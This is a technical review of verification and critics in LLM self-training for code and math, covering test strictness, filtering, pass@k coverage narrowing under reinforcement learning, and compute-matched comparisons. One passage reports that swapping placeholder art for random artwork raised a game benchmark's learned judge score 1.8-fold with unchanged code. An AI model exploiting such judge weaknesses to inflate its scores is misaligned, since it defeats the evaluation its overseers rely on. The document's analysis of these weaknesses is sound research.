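A strict verifier can do harm if its tests are wrong or if it removes too many hard problems. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) studied tests written by language models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the solutions and the tests in most of the experiments. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 70,000 selected solutions plus a fixed set of other data, and averaged each result over three training runs.

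Requiring two passing tests instead of one raised accuracy by about three points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The extra tests disproportionately removed hard problems. In a separate experiment, training sets with more hard problems beat sets with more easy ones by six points, even though a solution had to pass only 60% of its tests.

Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests also worked better than accepting only those that passed every test, but the benefit depended on the tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement from 100% to 70% raised the score by a point when the tests targeted edge cases, but lowered it by half a point when the tests were simple.

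This is partly because many rejections were mistakes. Programming experts reviewed the tests for 300 problems and judged only 21% of them both correct and complete. Of the solutions that had failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by the less experienced reviewers.

Correctness still matters. Gureja and colleagues also trained on two sets of solutions to the same 41,000 problems, one labeled correct and the other incorrect. The model trained on the correct set scored three points higher. The two sets differed greatly in quality, as solutions labeled correct passed an average of 85% of their tests and those labeled incorrect only 5%.

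The results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that programs passing every test were the best training data. On APPS, training on these programs scored one point higher than training on all programs that passed at least half the tests. But Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests, while Gureja and colleagues used model-written tests that rejected many good solutions. Zhou and colleagues also kept the mix of problems fixed in their controlled APPS experiments on precision and recall, whereas the looser threshold in Gureja and colleagues' study let in more hard problems. Strictness therefore seems to help when the tests are reliable and every problem still has some accepted solutions.

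The same study comes closest to testing whether a critic merely makes up for weak tests. Instead of using tests, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick one solution that looked correct from several attempts at each problem. Training on these picks worked better than training on solutions that passed the simple tests, and about as well as training on solutions that passed the more demanding ones, as the repair explanation predicts.

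Only about a third of the judge's selections overlapped with those of the demanding tests, though, so combining the two could beat either one. The judges were also general-purpose models choosing from all attempts, so a critic trained to rank only the attempts that passed the verifier might behave differently.

### How much filtering gives over none

A developer should know what ordinary filtering contributes before adding a stricter check or a critic. This contribution depends heavily on the source of the outputs.

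Filtering can determine whether training a model on its own outputs helps. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, on its own coding-agent trajectories. With 1,181 unfiltered examples, its average score on five benchmarks fell from 40.5% to 20.5%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 60.8% to 9.0%. With the same number of filtered examples, the average rose to 42.1%. Filtering therefore helped almost entirely by preventing damage. The small gain over the original model came from one scientific programming benchmark, while the average of the other four fell slightly.

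That filter used a learned score rather than a test suite, with GLM-4.6 scoring each patch against the reference patch. Trajectories that scored below 0.8 went back for up to three revisions before being discarded, so the filtered set also benefited from feedback. Wrong patches alone don't seem to explain such a severe collapse without filtering, since He and colleagues' model lost just 4.5 points when trained only on failing programs. Long agent runs can also contain loops and abandoned work, which would be worse examples than a short wrong program.

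Verified Self-Improvement reports a milder version of the same result. Training on one unfiltered solution per problem lowered GSM8K accuracy to 73.2% after five rounds, while answer-only filtering raised it to 85.8%. The answer check made a difference of 12.6 points, and the extra rules made a difference of 5.2 points.

Filtering matters less when a stronger model writes the data. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on Qwen3.7-Max's solutions to command-line tasks. The ± figures show the variation across six test runs.

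| Training tasks | All trajectories | Only those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in one codebase | 56.0% ± 3.3 (35,100 examples) | 56.4% ± 2.6 (25,400) |
| Tasks across two codebases | 53.2% ± 2.1 (7,100 examples) | 55.4% ± 2.7 (3,500) |

The untrained model scored 46.2%, so most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model, whether or not its work passed the tests. Filtering helped more on tasks across two codebases, where the stronger model passed only 49% of the time, compared with 72% on simpler tasks, but even there the gain was within the variation between runs. A study that filters a stronger model's work may therefore underestimate how much a verifier matters in self-training.

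### Choosing between a stricter check and a learned score

If a fuller check exists for every training task, the developer should usually run it. A critic trained on its results can only approximate them. The fuller check can also remove tasks where every output that passed the original verifier is wrong, which ranking the outputs cannot do.

A stricter check can take little extra compute per project. The build check and the strict launch check each start the game engine once per project. But the strict check accepts about one twelfth as many projects, so filling a training set of the same size takes about twelve times as many candidates at first. The developer also needs to count the tasks for which the stricter check rejects every output. If many of those tasks had correct outputs, the tests probably need fixing before anyone decides whether to add a critic.

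A critic makes more sense when the fuller check is too slow or covers only some tasks. He et al. got authoritative verdicts by submitting programs to programming contest websites, but this was far too slow to provide rewards during training. A developer could submit a few thousand programs, train a critic on the verdicts, and use it to screen the rest. Lee and Liang's three-stage self-judgment shows that a learned filter can also help when there are no reference answers.

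Some qualities have no exact check. A launch test cannot show whether a game follows its brief or is good to play, so a learned judge may be the only option, but it can be manipulated. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a game's solid-color placeholders with randomly chosen artwork, the benchmark's judge scored its art 1.8 times as high, although the code had not changed. A developer who needs such a judge can still run the launch test first, so that the judge ranks only games that start.

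## What repeated rounds do to the model's reach

Stricter checks and critics both improve the training set for a single round, but a developer who repeats the loop usually hopes that each round will also make the next more productive, until the generator solves tasks its first version never could. A rising score isn't enough to establish this, because the score also rises when the generator gets more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

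### Comparing two models at small and large k

Researchers test whether training has amplified existing abilities or added new ones by comparing the starting and trained models on pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k samples, at small and large k. If the trained model leads at small k but the starting model overtakes it at large k, training has mostly raised the frequency of solutions the starting model could already produce, which is amplification. If the trained model stays ahead at every k, it may have learned something new.

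Suppose a model initially solves each of two tasks on 10% of attempts, and training raises its success rate to 80% on the first task but lowers it to 0.1% on the second.

| Samples per task | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 53% |

The trained model is four times as likely to be right on a first attempt, yet with 64 attempts it usually solves only one of the two tasks. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off in terms of the error rate's average and variation across problems. For a given average error rate, pass@k is highest when the model succeeds equally often on every problem.

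The test is better at detecting lost coverage than new capability. Any finite number of samples, k, gives only a lower bound on what the starting model can reach, since the next sample might solve a task that the first 64 did not. Even if the trained model is still ahead at the largest k anyone has tried, the starting model might catch up with more samples.

### Two rounds on the string programs

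Strozzi applied this test to the string-program generator, which had already learned the language from programs of up to three pieces. In each of two self-training rounds, the generator attempted new tasks and trained only on its correct programs from that round. Strozzi repeated the process with four training seeds and measured pass@8 on two banks of 200 tasks.

| Task bank | Gain in first round (points) | Gain in second round (points) |
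|---|---|---|
| Easy (up to three pieces) | 7.2 ± 1.8 | 1.9 ± 2.8 |
| Hard (up to four pieces) | 5.1 ± 1.7 | 2.8 ± 1.3 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the four runs. On average, the second round produced smaller gains than the first on both banks, and in one run the score on the easy bank fell. In the original run, though, the gain on the hard bank, averaged over six evaluation splits, rose from 3.2 points to 3.9. This would suggest that gains were accelerating if the other runs had shown the same increase.

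Strozzi attributes the slowdown to shrinking headroom, which is probably part of the explanation, but the gains fell faster than the headroom did. If the starting generator's pass@64 marks what was within reach, the first round closed about 33% of the distance to it on the easy bank, and the second closed only 13% of what remained. On the hard bank, the figures were 26% and 19%. Two rounds give only one change in the rate of improvement, so the trend could look different over ten.

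The comparison at 64 samples is more informative. These are the results for the original run:

| Task bank | Samples per task | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

On the easy bank, going from 8 samples to 64 added 22 points for the starting generator but only 8.5 for the trained one. The crossover appeared in all four runs. At 64 samples, the trained generators solved 6 to 13 fewer easy tasks than the starting one, and 7 to 15 fewer hard ones. The runs seem to share one 64-sample measurement of the starting generator, so if that result was unusually high, all four trained generators would look worse. But Strozzi puts the noise between evaluation splits at about two points, and most of these deficits are larger than that.

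Strozzi also looked for kinds of task that the starting generator could never solve, because a rise from zero would suggest a new ability. The generator already solved some kinds of four-piece task 25% to 50% of the time, though it had trained only on tasks with at most three pieces. The kinds with no successes had only three to five tasks each. If the true success rate is 20%, a group of four tasks will show no successes 41% of the time. When measured on more tasks, the same kinds had success rates of 5% to 38%.

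### More varied programs, narrower coverage

The programs collected for training became more varied as coverage narrowed. For tasks the generator solved during data collection, the average number of different correct programs per task rose from 2.79 to 4.05.

These trends are compatible because the average covers only solved tasks. If a task's success rate rises from 30% to 80%, eight samples contain 6.4 correct programs on average instead of 2.4, so they can include more distinct programs. A task that the generator stops solving drops out of the average.

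Coverage at large k depends on tasks with low success rates, which supply little training data. A generator that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time. The task then adds no training data that round, while training on other tasks changes the weights its rare solutions depend on. The ideal filtering calculation, in which pass@k never falls, leaves out both effects. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same process in reinforcement learning and predicts that the losses will fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. A test on 3,000 problems with three training seeds agreed with this prediction.

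### Tasks where every fitting program was wrong

With 64 samples per task, the starting generator wrote a program that fit both visible examples on 79.0% of the easy tasks and 68.5% of the hard ones. It wrote a correct program on 68.0% of the easy tasks and 57.5% of the hard ones. So on 22 tasks in each bank (11%), it wrote programs that fit the examples but no correct ones.

No selector can help with these tasks, because there is no correct program to choose. A third visible example might expose the error but would not supply the correct program.

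Selecting among 64 samples can't solve a task if all of them failed, but self-training might. After 64 failures, a success rate as high as 4.6% is still plausible, so a larger sample would probably solve some of these tasks. What the generator learns on other tasks might also make correct programs for these more likely. Strozzi calls these tasks the real limit of the approach and says that neither selection nor self-training from a fixed base can solve them. That claim is too strong for self-training.

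### Why the critic has less to do each round

A critic helps only on mixed tasks, where some of the outputs that pass verification are correct and others are wrong. Its overall gain is the share of tasks that are mixed, multiplied by how much more often its pick is correct than a random pick on those tasks. Self-training tends to shrink both. As the model improves, more tasks have only correct outputs left after verification, and a random pick is right more often on the tasks that are still mixed, which leaves the critic less room to do better.

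At the start, 24% of Strozzi's tasks were mixed, and the critic beat the unranked pick by 39 points on them, for an overall gain of about nine points. Suppose self-training cut the mixed share to 16% and raised the unranked pick's accuracy on mixed tasks from 53% to 65%. A critic that was still right on 92.5% of those tasks would then add only 4.4 points overall. These later figures are invented. Strozzi reports that disagreement among survivors fell over the rounds, but gives no critic results for the later generators.

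Narrowing also reduces disagreement, even if the generator has not improved. A generator that writes almost the same program every time will produce survivors that agree whether they are right or wrong. Dang and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning on GSM8K concentrated a model's samples on a single line of reasoning for each problem. In self-training, that would leave some tasks that had both right and wrong survivors with only one kind, so ranking the survivors would not help.

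A critic may also become outdated, because it learned from the mistakes of an earlier generator. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, offer some indirect evidence that this happens slowly. They planted arithmetic errors in the solutions of a one-billion-parameter model and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. The classifiers were about equally accurate at all 13 checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. Bangera and Gupta suggest that a detector trained early should keep working, but similar accuracy at each checkpoint does not prove that one detector would work at all of them.

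The decline is not inevitable. If the developer moves to harder tasks as the generator improves, the outputs that survive filtering may start to differ from one another again.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Most research on whether training extends a model's reach concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR uses the same kind of verifier as self-training, but most versions also make rejected outputs less likely.

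*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning (RL) does not expand a model's reasoning capacity. It compares base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k samples. The trained models scored higher with one sample, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

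A base model might outscore the trained model at large k through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 24 of them at least one derivation was sound. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise the pass@k curve well above the base model's.

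Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained for much longer on a varied set of tasks, penalized drift from a reference model and periodically reset that reference. According to Strozzi's summary, pass@k rose across the whole range of k, and the trained model solved problems on which the base model had failed in every sample. Some were graph-coloring problems larger than any in the training data.

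The two sides can both be right about their own experiments, because the tasks and the length of training differ. Strozzi's loop is closer to the setting where one would expect the model's reach not to expand, since it had two rounds, no exploration bonus, and a verifier that let through only programs the generator had already found.

### What the 2026 studies found

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL, with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into the parts due to finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and reach. Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight completed attempts, minus the same quantity with the models swapped. The subtraction matters because eight attempts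 can miss a solvable problem by chance.

Gains in reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five held up as real gains in reach. In the largest group, the starting model solved 87 of 121 problems when given 56 more samples. With output limited to about 8,000 tokens, as in ProRL's training, ProRL's whole physics gain came from finishing its answers more often.

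The definition of reach affects this result. Yang excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it ran out of tokens at least once, because it might solve them with a larger token limit. Counting them as unsolved by the starting model would raise ProRL's reach to 6.7 points.

Other results suggest that repeated rounds expand the model's reach. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on the task. It also tested replay, which mixes correct outputs from earlier in training into later updates.

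| Task and model | Base pass@64 | Standard RL | RL with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.4% | 31.8% | 59.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.8% | 70.3% | 83.7% |

Standard training raised coverage on both kinds of puzzle and lowered it in mathematics and code. Guessing can explain much of the base model's score on the puzzles, so those results need careful interpretation.

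In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, the model has to work out which of three to seven people always tell the truth. Labelling each person at random would be right 4.8% of the time, averaged across the five sizes, and would solve about 78% of the puzzles within 64 tries. The base model scored 6.5% with one try and 76.4% with 64. Its score with 64 tries is therefore little evidence that it could reason through these puzzles. After standard training, it was right on 93.4% of first attempts, which guessing cannot explain and looks much more like a new skill.

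The letter-arithmetic result suggests the opposite. These puzzles replace the digits in a sum with letters, and the base model solved them on 0.4% of attempts. If that rate were the same for every puzzle, its pass@64 would be 22.6%, almost exactly the measured figure, and it would solve 98% with 1,000 samples, overtaking the trained model. Training raised pass@64 to 31.8%, but the trained model scored the same with one sample, so the extra attempts didn't help.

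*Steepest Paths First* (2026) found a large gap between answers and reasoning on mathematics as well. It tested a model on 50 hard problems before reinforcement learning, with the model's reasoning mode switched off. The model reached the right answer at least once on 48% of the problems, but a judge accepted the reasoning on only 16%. Reinforcement learning raised the scores in this mode, largely by restoring behavior that the prompt had suppressed, but did not extend coverage beyond what the model could already reach in its normal reasoning mode.

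*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clearer counterexample from a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of problems within 256 samples, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. However, the gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256. The starting model had also been fine-tuned, so reinforcement learning may have recovered some coverage lost during fine-tuning.

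Smaller studies are weaker evidence than they first appear. In Bangera and Gupta's study, pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is a gain of only three problems out of 128. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 samples. The base model already succeeded on 23.5% of attempts at those problems, so they were not far out of its reach before training.

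A model can learn to solve new problems even as its total coverage falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

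Those updates taught the model only which answers to avoid, since every attempt had failed. Self-training on verified outputs can't learn from such failures, because a task where every attempt fails supplies no examples. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from reinforcement learning to self-training that keeps every verified output.

Researchers disagree partly over what counts as a new capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making single steps more reliable lets a model complete long solutions that were previously out of reach. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time completes the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds more than a third of the time. A researcher who draws 10,000 samples from the base model would find correct solutions and call the improvement amplification, while one who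 stops at 256 would often find none and call it a new capability.

As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that standard recipes narrow a model's reach in mathematics and code, though at least some of the losses at large k are avoidable. Expansion looks most convincing where the starting model is weak and the training tasks keep yielding successes. Strozzi's crossover fits the narrowing pattern, but it comes from one four-billion-parameter model, one small language and two rounds. It can't establish what would happen with a larger model over many rounds, or with a verifier and sampling method that encouraged exploration.

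### Keeping coverage while training

The simplest remedy, which needs no new data, is to take an equal average of the weights of an early fine-tuning checkpoint and a late one. Dang and colleagues found that the early checkpoint had better pass@k at large k, while the late one had better pass@1. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost coverage and also improved pass@1. Raising the sampling temperature instead increased variety but reduced accuracy.

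The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data than either the early or the late checkpoint. This is relevant to repeated rounds, where each model generates the next training set, but most of the experiments used models of 0.5 and 2 billion parameters trained on existing solutions instead of their own. Averaging a generator from before self-training with one from after it would be an easy way to test whether the result holds for models trained on their own solutions.

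Another option is to keep training on earlier successes. Shen and colleagues collected correct solutions from a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned two copies of the base model on them, one in the original order and one in random order. Shuffling raised Qwen2.5-3B's pass@1 in mathematics from 23.2% to 26.0% and its pass@64 from 51.9% to 59.4%. Both copies trained on the same solutions, so the in-order copy scored lower because it saw them in sequence and forgot the earlier ones.

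A developer can replay old solutions but cannot shuffle in ones the model has not produced yet. In mathematics and code, replay brought pass@64 back to within about three points of the base model's, but did not raise coverage above the base model's. Pass@1 was higher or about the same as with standard training. Strozzi's rounds used no earlier data, so adding the programs from previous rounds is an obvious thing to try.

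Training less on easy problems also helps preserve pass@256. In one of Chen and colleagues' recipes, 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 38.5% but lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 73.7%. Leaving out problems that the model solved in at least six of eight attempts gave 37.9% pass@1 and 77.2% pass@256. Stopping after five passes gave 36.3% and 77.4%. In self-training, a developer could similarly drop tasks on which nearly every attempt passes, since these are overrepresented when every verified output is kept.

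Zhou's method protects hard problems more directly. If none of eight samples from the base model solves a problem, the method stops rewarding answers to it and instead penalizes drift from the base model. Across three training seeds, the method achieved better pass@1 and large-k coverage than ordinary reinforcement learning. This kind of protection can only preserve rare solutions that the model already produces.

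A developer can also change the training examples or their weights. *DIVE* (2025) compares ways of increasing variety in iterative self-improvement. It draws 10 or 50 solutions per question and builds preference pairs from that pool. *PriFT* (2026) uses the pretrained model's probabilities to guide fine-tuning. Its results kept improving as the number of samples rose to 64, while those of a method that reweighted tokens by the current model's probabilities leveled off sooner.

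Variety within each task may not be enough. Strozzi's training sets contained more distinct programs per solved task in later rounds, but coverage still fell. Selecting varied outputs doesn't help with tasks that have no verified outputs, so a developer also needs to check large-k coverage on a fixed set of tasks after each round.

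## Comparisons at equal compute

A critic uses compute that could go to more samples or more training. Most of the comparisons so far matched the number of training examples or updates and ignored the compute used to choose the data. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* that comparing methods at equal training compute shows which data are better, but the total compute must also be equal to show whether the selection was worthwhile.

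In one example, selected data beat random data when both get 100 units of training compute, but choosing the data takes another 20 units. A developer with only 100 units in total can train for 80 units on the selected data or for nearly 100 on random data. Which model ends up better depends on how much the last 20 units of training would have helped.

### What each option costs

A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it generates, and full fine-tuning needs about 6P per token. If the outputs kept for training are as long as the rest, the cost of fine-tuning relative to sampling is

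3 × passes through the data × share of outputs kept.

In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), the model trains on about 100 of every 6,000 programs it samples for a task, so fine-tuning adds only 5% to the compute used for sampling. Sampling 6,000 programs, fine-tuning, and then sampling 6,000 more did far better than using the same compute to sample 12,600 programs from the original model.

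Keeping every verified output can make training take more compute than sampling. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) kept 7,961 of 19,200 outputs and made four training passes through them. By this formula, that training takes about five times as much compute as the sampling, though the true figure is lower because Chaudhry trained only an adapter. A critic that discards four out of five verified outputs would save most of the training compute, which partly offsets the compute the critic itself needs.

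A critic uses much more compute when it writes out its reasoning than when it only outputs a score. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each competition problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic that reads each solution once and outputs a score added 2% to the compute, while a critic that writes out its reasoning added about 155%. On AIME 2025, the score-only critic's top choice was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote, but combining the two gave 69.1%.

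Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a formula for critics that write. With S solutions, V written verdicts on each, and verdicts λ times as long as solutions, the cost in units of one solution is

S × (1 + λV).

If a model generates eight solutions and a critic writes one verdict on each, with each verdict twice as long as a solution, the total compute equals that of generating 24 solutions. If a verifier first removes three quarters of the solutions, the critic judges only two and the total falls to 12. Without such a verifier, Singhi and colleagues' critic needed eight times as much compute as majority voting to perform equally well.

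Training the critic may take more compute than running it. Montgomery and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each of 32,000 problems, discarded every problem on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong, and trained on 11,420 groups of solutions. A self-training round with 10,000 tasks and eight samples each produces 80,000 outputs, a quarter of the 320,000 they sampled. A developer can avoid much of this compute by training the critic on the generator's own outputs, as Strozzi did, but still has to run the fuller check that labels them. Evolving a filter, as Kim and colleagues did, also requires model calls.

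Reuse spreads the compute for selection over several training runs. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) trained over 600 models and counted the compute for both selection and training against one budget. Selection methods that needed a lot of compute were almost never the best choice for a single run. By their estimates, selecting by a model's perplexity (how poorly it predicts a text) is worth the compute when the model being trained is about five times as large as the one doing the selecting, and selecting by gradients when it is about ten times as large. In instruction tuning, Luo and colleagues found that RDS+ beat random selection at every dataset size but justified its extra compute only once the selected set reached about 326,000 examples.

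### Eight samples with a critic, or more without one

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of an unranked pick. Let a be the chance that a sample is right and passes the verifier, and s the chance that it passes at all. With N samples, the pick is right with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the verifier's precision and the second is the chance that anything passes. More samples raise only the second.

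In a hypothetical set of equally hard tasks, 10% of the samples on each task are correct and pass the verifier, 10% are incorrect but also pass, and the verifier rejects the other 80%. The critic picks a correct sample on 90% of the tasks where both correct and incorrect samples pass.

| Samples per task | Verifier ceiling | Unranked pick | Critic's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 42% | 54% |
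| 16 | 81% | 49% | 75% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% | 87% |

Going from 8 samples to 32 produces at least one right answer on nearly every task, but half the samples that pass verification are still wrong, so picking one without ranking them is right at most 50% of the time. Using the critic to pick from 8 samples does better than that. Even if the critic wrote a verdict twice as long as a solution for each sample that passed, the total compute would be about that of 11 samples, and picking from 11 samples without a critic is right 46% of the time.

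The same holds for a training set with one survivor per task. Without ranking, half the examples are wrong however many samples the developer draws, but with the critic the share of wrong examples falls from 35% at eight samples to 13% at 32. Extra samples and a critic therefore complement each other here, as long as the critic stays as accurate on the larger pool.

With a stricter verifier and harder tasks, doubling the samples helps much more than adding a critic. If 2% of samples are right and 0.2% are wrong but pass, an unranked pick from eight samples succeeds on 14.8% of tasks. A perfect critic would raise that to 14.9%, while doubling the samples would raise it to 27.2% without a critic. Iyengar proves that, with N samples, a perfect critic can improve on an unranked pick by at most N times the share of all samples that are wrong but pass, which is 1.6 percentage points here. A developer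 can estimate that limit from a small labelled sample before training a critic.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes extra samples less valuable than these examples suggest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%.

Running the verifier several times on the same output helps only if its verdicts vary. A deterministic test suite returns the same result every time. A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts, but taking a majority vote can lower precision if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For example, if voting raises acceptance from 80% to 90% for right outputs and from 30% to 36% for wrong ones, precision falls slightly. Judges also commonly make the same errors. On one mathematics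 benchmark, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges.

A developer can also generate more samples with the same compute by using a smaller model. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared Gemma2-9B with Gemma2-27B, which uses three times as much compute per sample. At equal sampling compute, the smaller model solved 11% more of the MATH training problems, but its false-positive rate was 7% higher. Models trained on the smaller model's solutions still performed better, so the extra coverage and variety outweighed the extra errors.

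### Step-level rewards at equal tokens

The most thorough equal-compute study concerns reinforcement learning. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, made 1,668 training runs on six models of up to four billion parameters. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several solutions to a problem and weights each one by

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

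If two of eight solutions are right, GRPO gives each right one a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so GRPO also learns from failed outputs, which self-training on verified outputs discards. If all eight get the same reward, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

A dense reward gives separate credit to each part of a solution. Singh and colleagues cut each solution at five points and had the model write four continuations from each cut. If one of the four continuations succeeds from the cut before a passage and three of the four succeed from the cut after it, the passage gets a credit of 0.5.

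Every method was limited to the same number of generated tokens, counting continuations that it scored and then discarded. The researchers also compared methods at equal training time, fixed their main hypotheses in advance, and used the same random seeds for each pair of methods. Continuations took up 91% of the tokens in training with the dense reward, so on Qwen2.5-1.5B it made 50 updates while ordinary GRPO made 584.

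The dense reward led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates but trailed in the other two comparisons. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of ordinary GRPO, in percentage points.

| Addition to GRPO | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, credit for changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
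| Learned critic, predicted success subtracted from the reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The deficit is smaller when compute is measured as training time, because generating a continuation is faster than training on one. It also depends on the setup. These runs limited solutions to 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the model's initial attempts. With a 768-token limit and equal training time, the reward with four continuations trailed by 3.3 points. The reward with one continuation trailed by 1.1 points, a gap that could be noise.

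The learned critics needed no continuations, but fitting them increased training time by nearly a quarter. They were simple linear models that took the generator's internal activations as input, and their squared error was only about 25% lower than that of a constant guess. A better critic might have helped more but taken longer to fit.

None of these critics ranked outputs that had already passed verification, so the size of the loss does not carry over to selection, though the same compute accounting applies. The tree search in Guan and colleagues' *rStar-Math* also values steps by where they lead. The paper compared training sets with equal numbers of solutions per problem, but the sets took different amounts of compute to produce.

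### A critic that chooses tasks

Singh and colleagues had more success with a critic that chose which problems to attempt and did not compare outputs. In each iteration, the critic predicted how often the model would solve each of 24 candidate problems. Training then used the six problems with predicted solve rates closest to one half, plus two chosen at random.

With the same number of tokens, Qwen3-0.6B trained with the critic ended 1.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO, and Qwen2.5-1.5B ended 0.8 ahead. With the same training time, the leads were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The control, which trained on eight candidates chosen at random from the same 24, trailed the critic by about as much as ordinary GRPO did. The critic's lead therefore came at least partly from its predictions, not only from the faster pass through the problem set.

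The other four models, however, showed no significant improvement on the same pool of problems. On Qwen3-0.6B, a lead of 1.9 points shrank to 0.5 when training ran twice as long. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on that model worked as well as the critic and required no extra compute.

Generating solutions and then discarding uninformative groups was 1.8 points worse than ordinary GRPO, because the discarded solutions used up the budget. By contrast, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports similar final accuracy for different splits of a fixed number of samples between testing problems and training on them.

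Problems that the model always solves give GRPO no training signal, but under the keep-all rule each one supplies a full set of examples, so there is less reason to expect a gain from removing them in self-training. Chaudhry tested this on synthetic counting problems by restricting keep-all training to problems that the base model had solved one to seven times out of eight. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set. Scores shifted by nearly as much, 2.3 points, when Chaudhry evaluated the same model on another machine, so the result shows no benefit from the restriction but doesn't clearly show harm.

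### Training on correct outputs against GRPO

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the keep-all rule comes close to GRPO, which also learns from failures, when the model keeps producing fresh samples. This suggests that the rule can be a reasonable use of compute even though it ignores failures. Each iteration sampled four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The baseline, RAFT, trained only on the correct ones. RAFT++ also corrects for how much the model has changed since it generated the samples, and limits the size of each update. The comparison uses average scores over three mathematics benchmarks.

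| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce, mixed-outcome problems only | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

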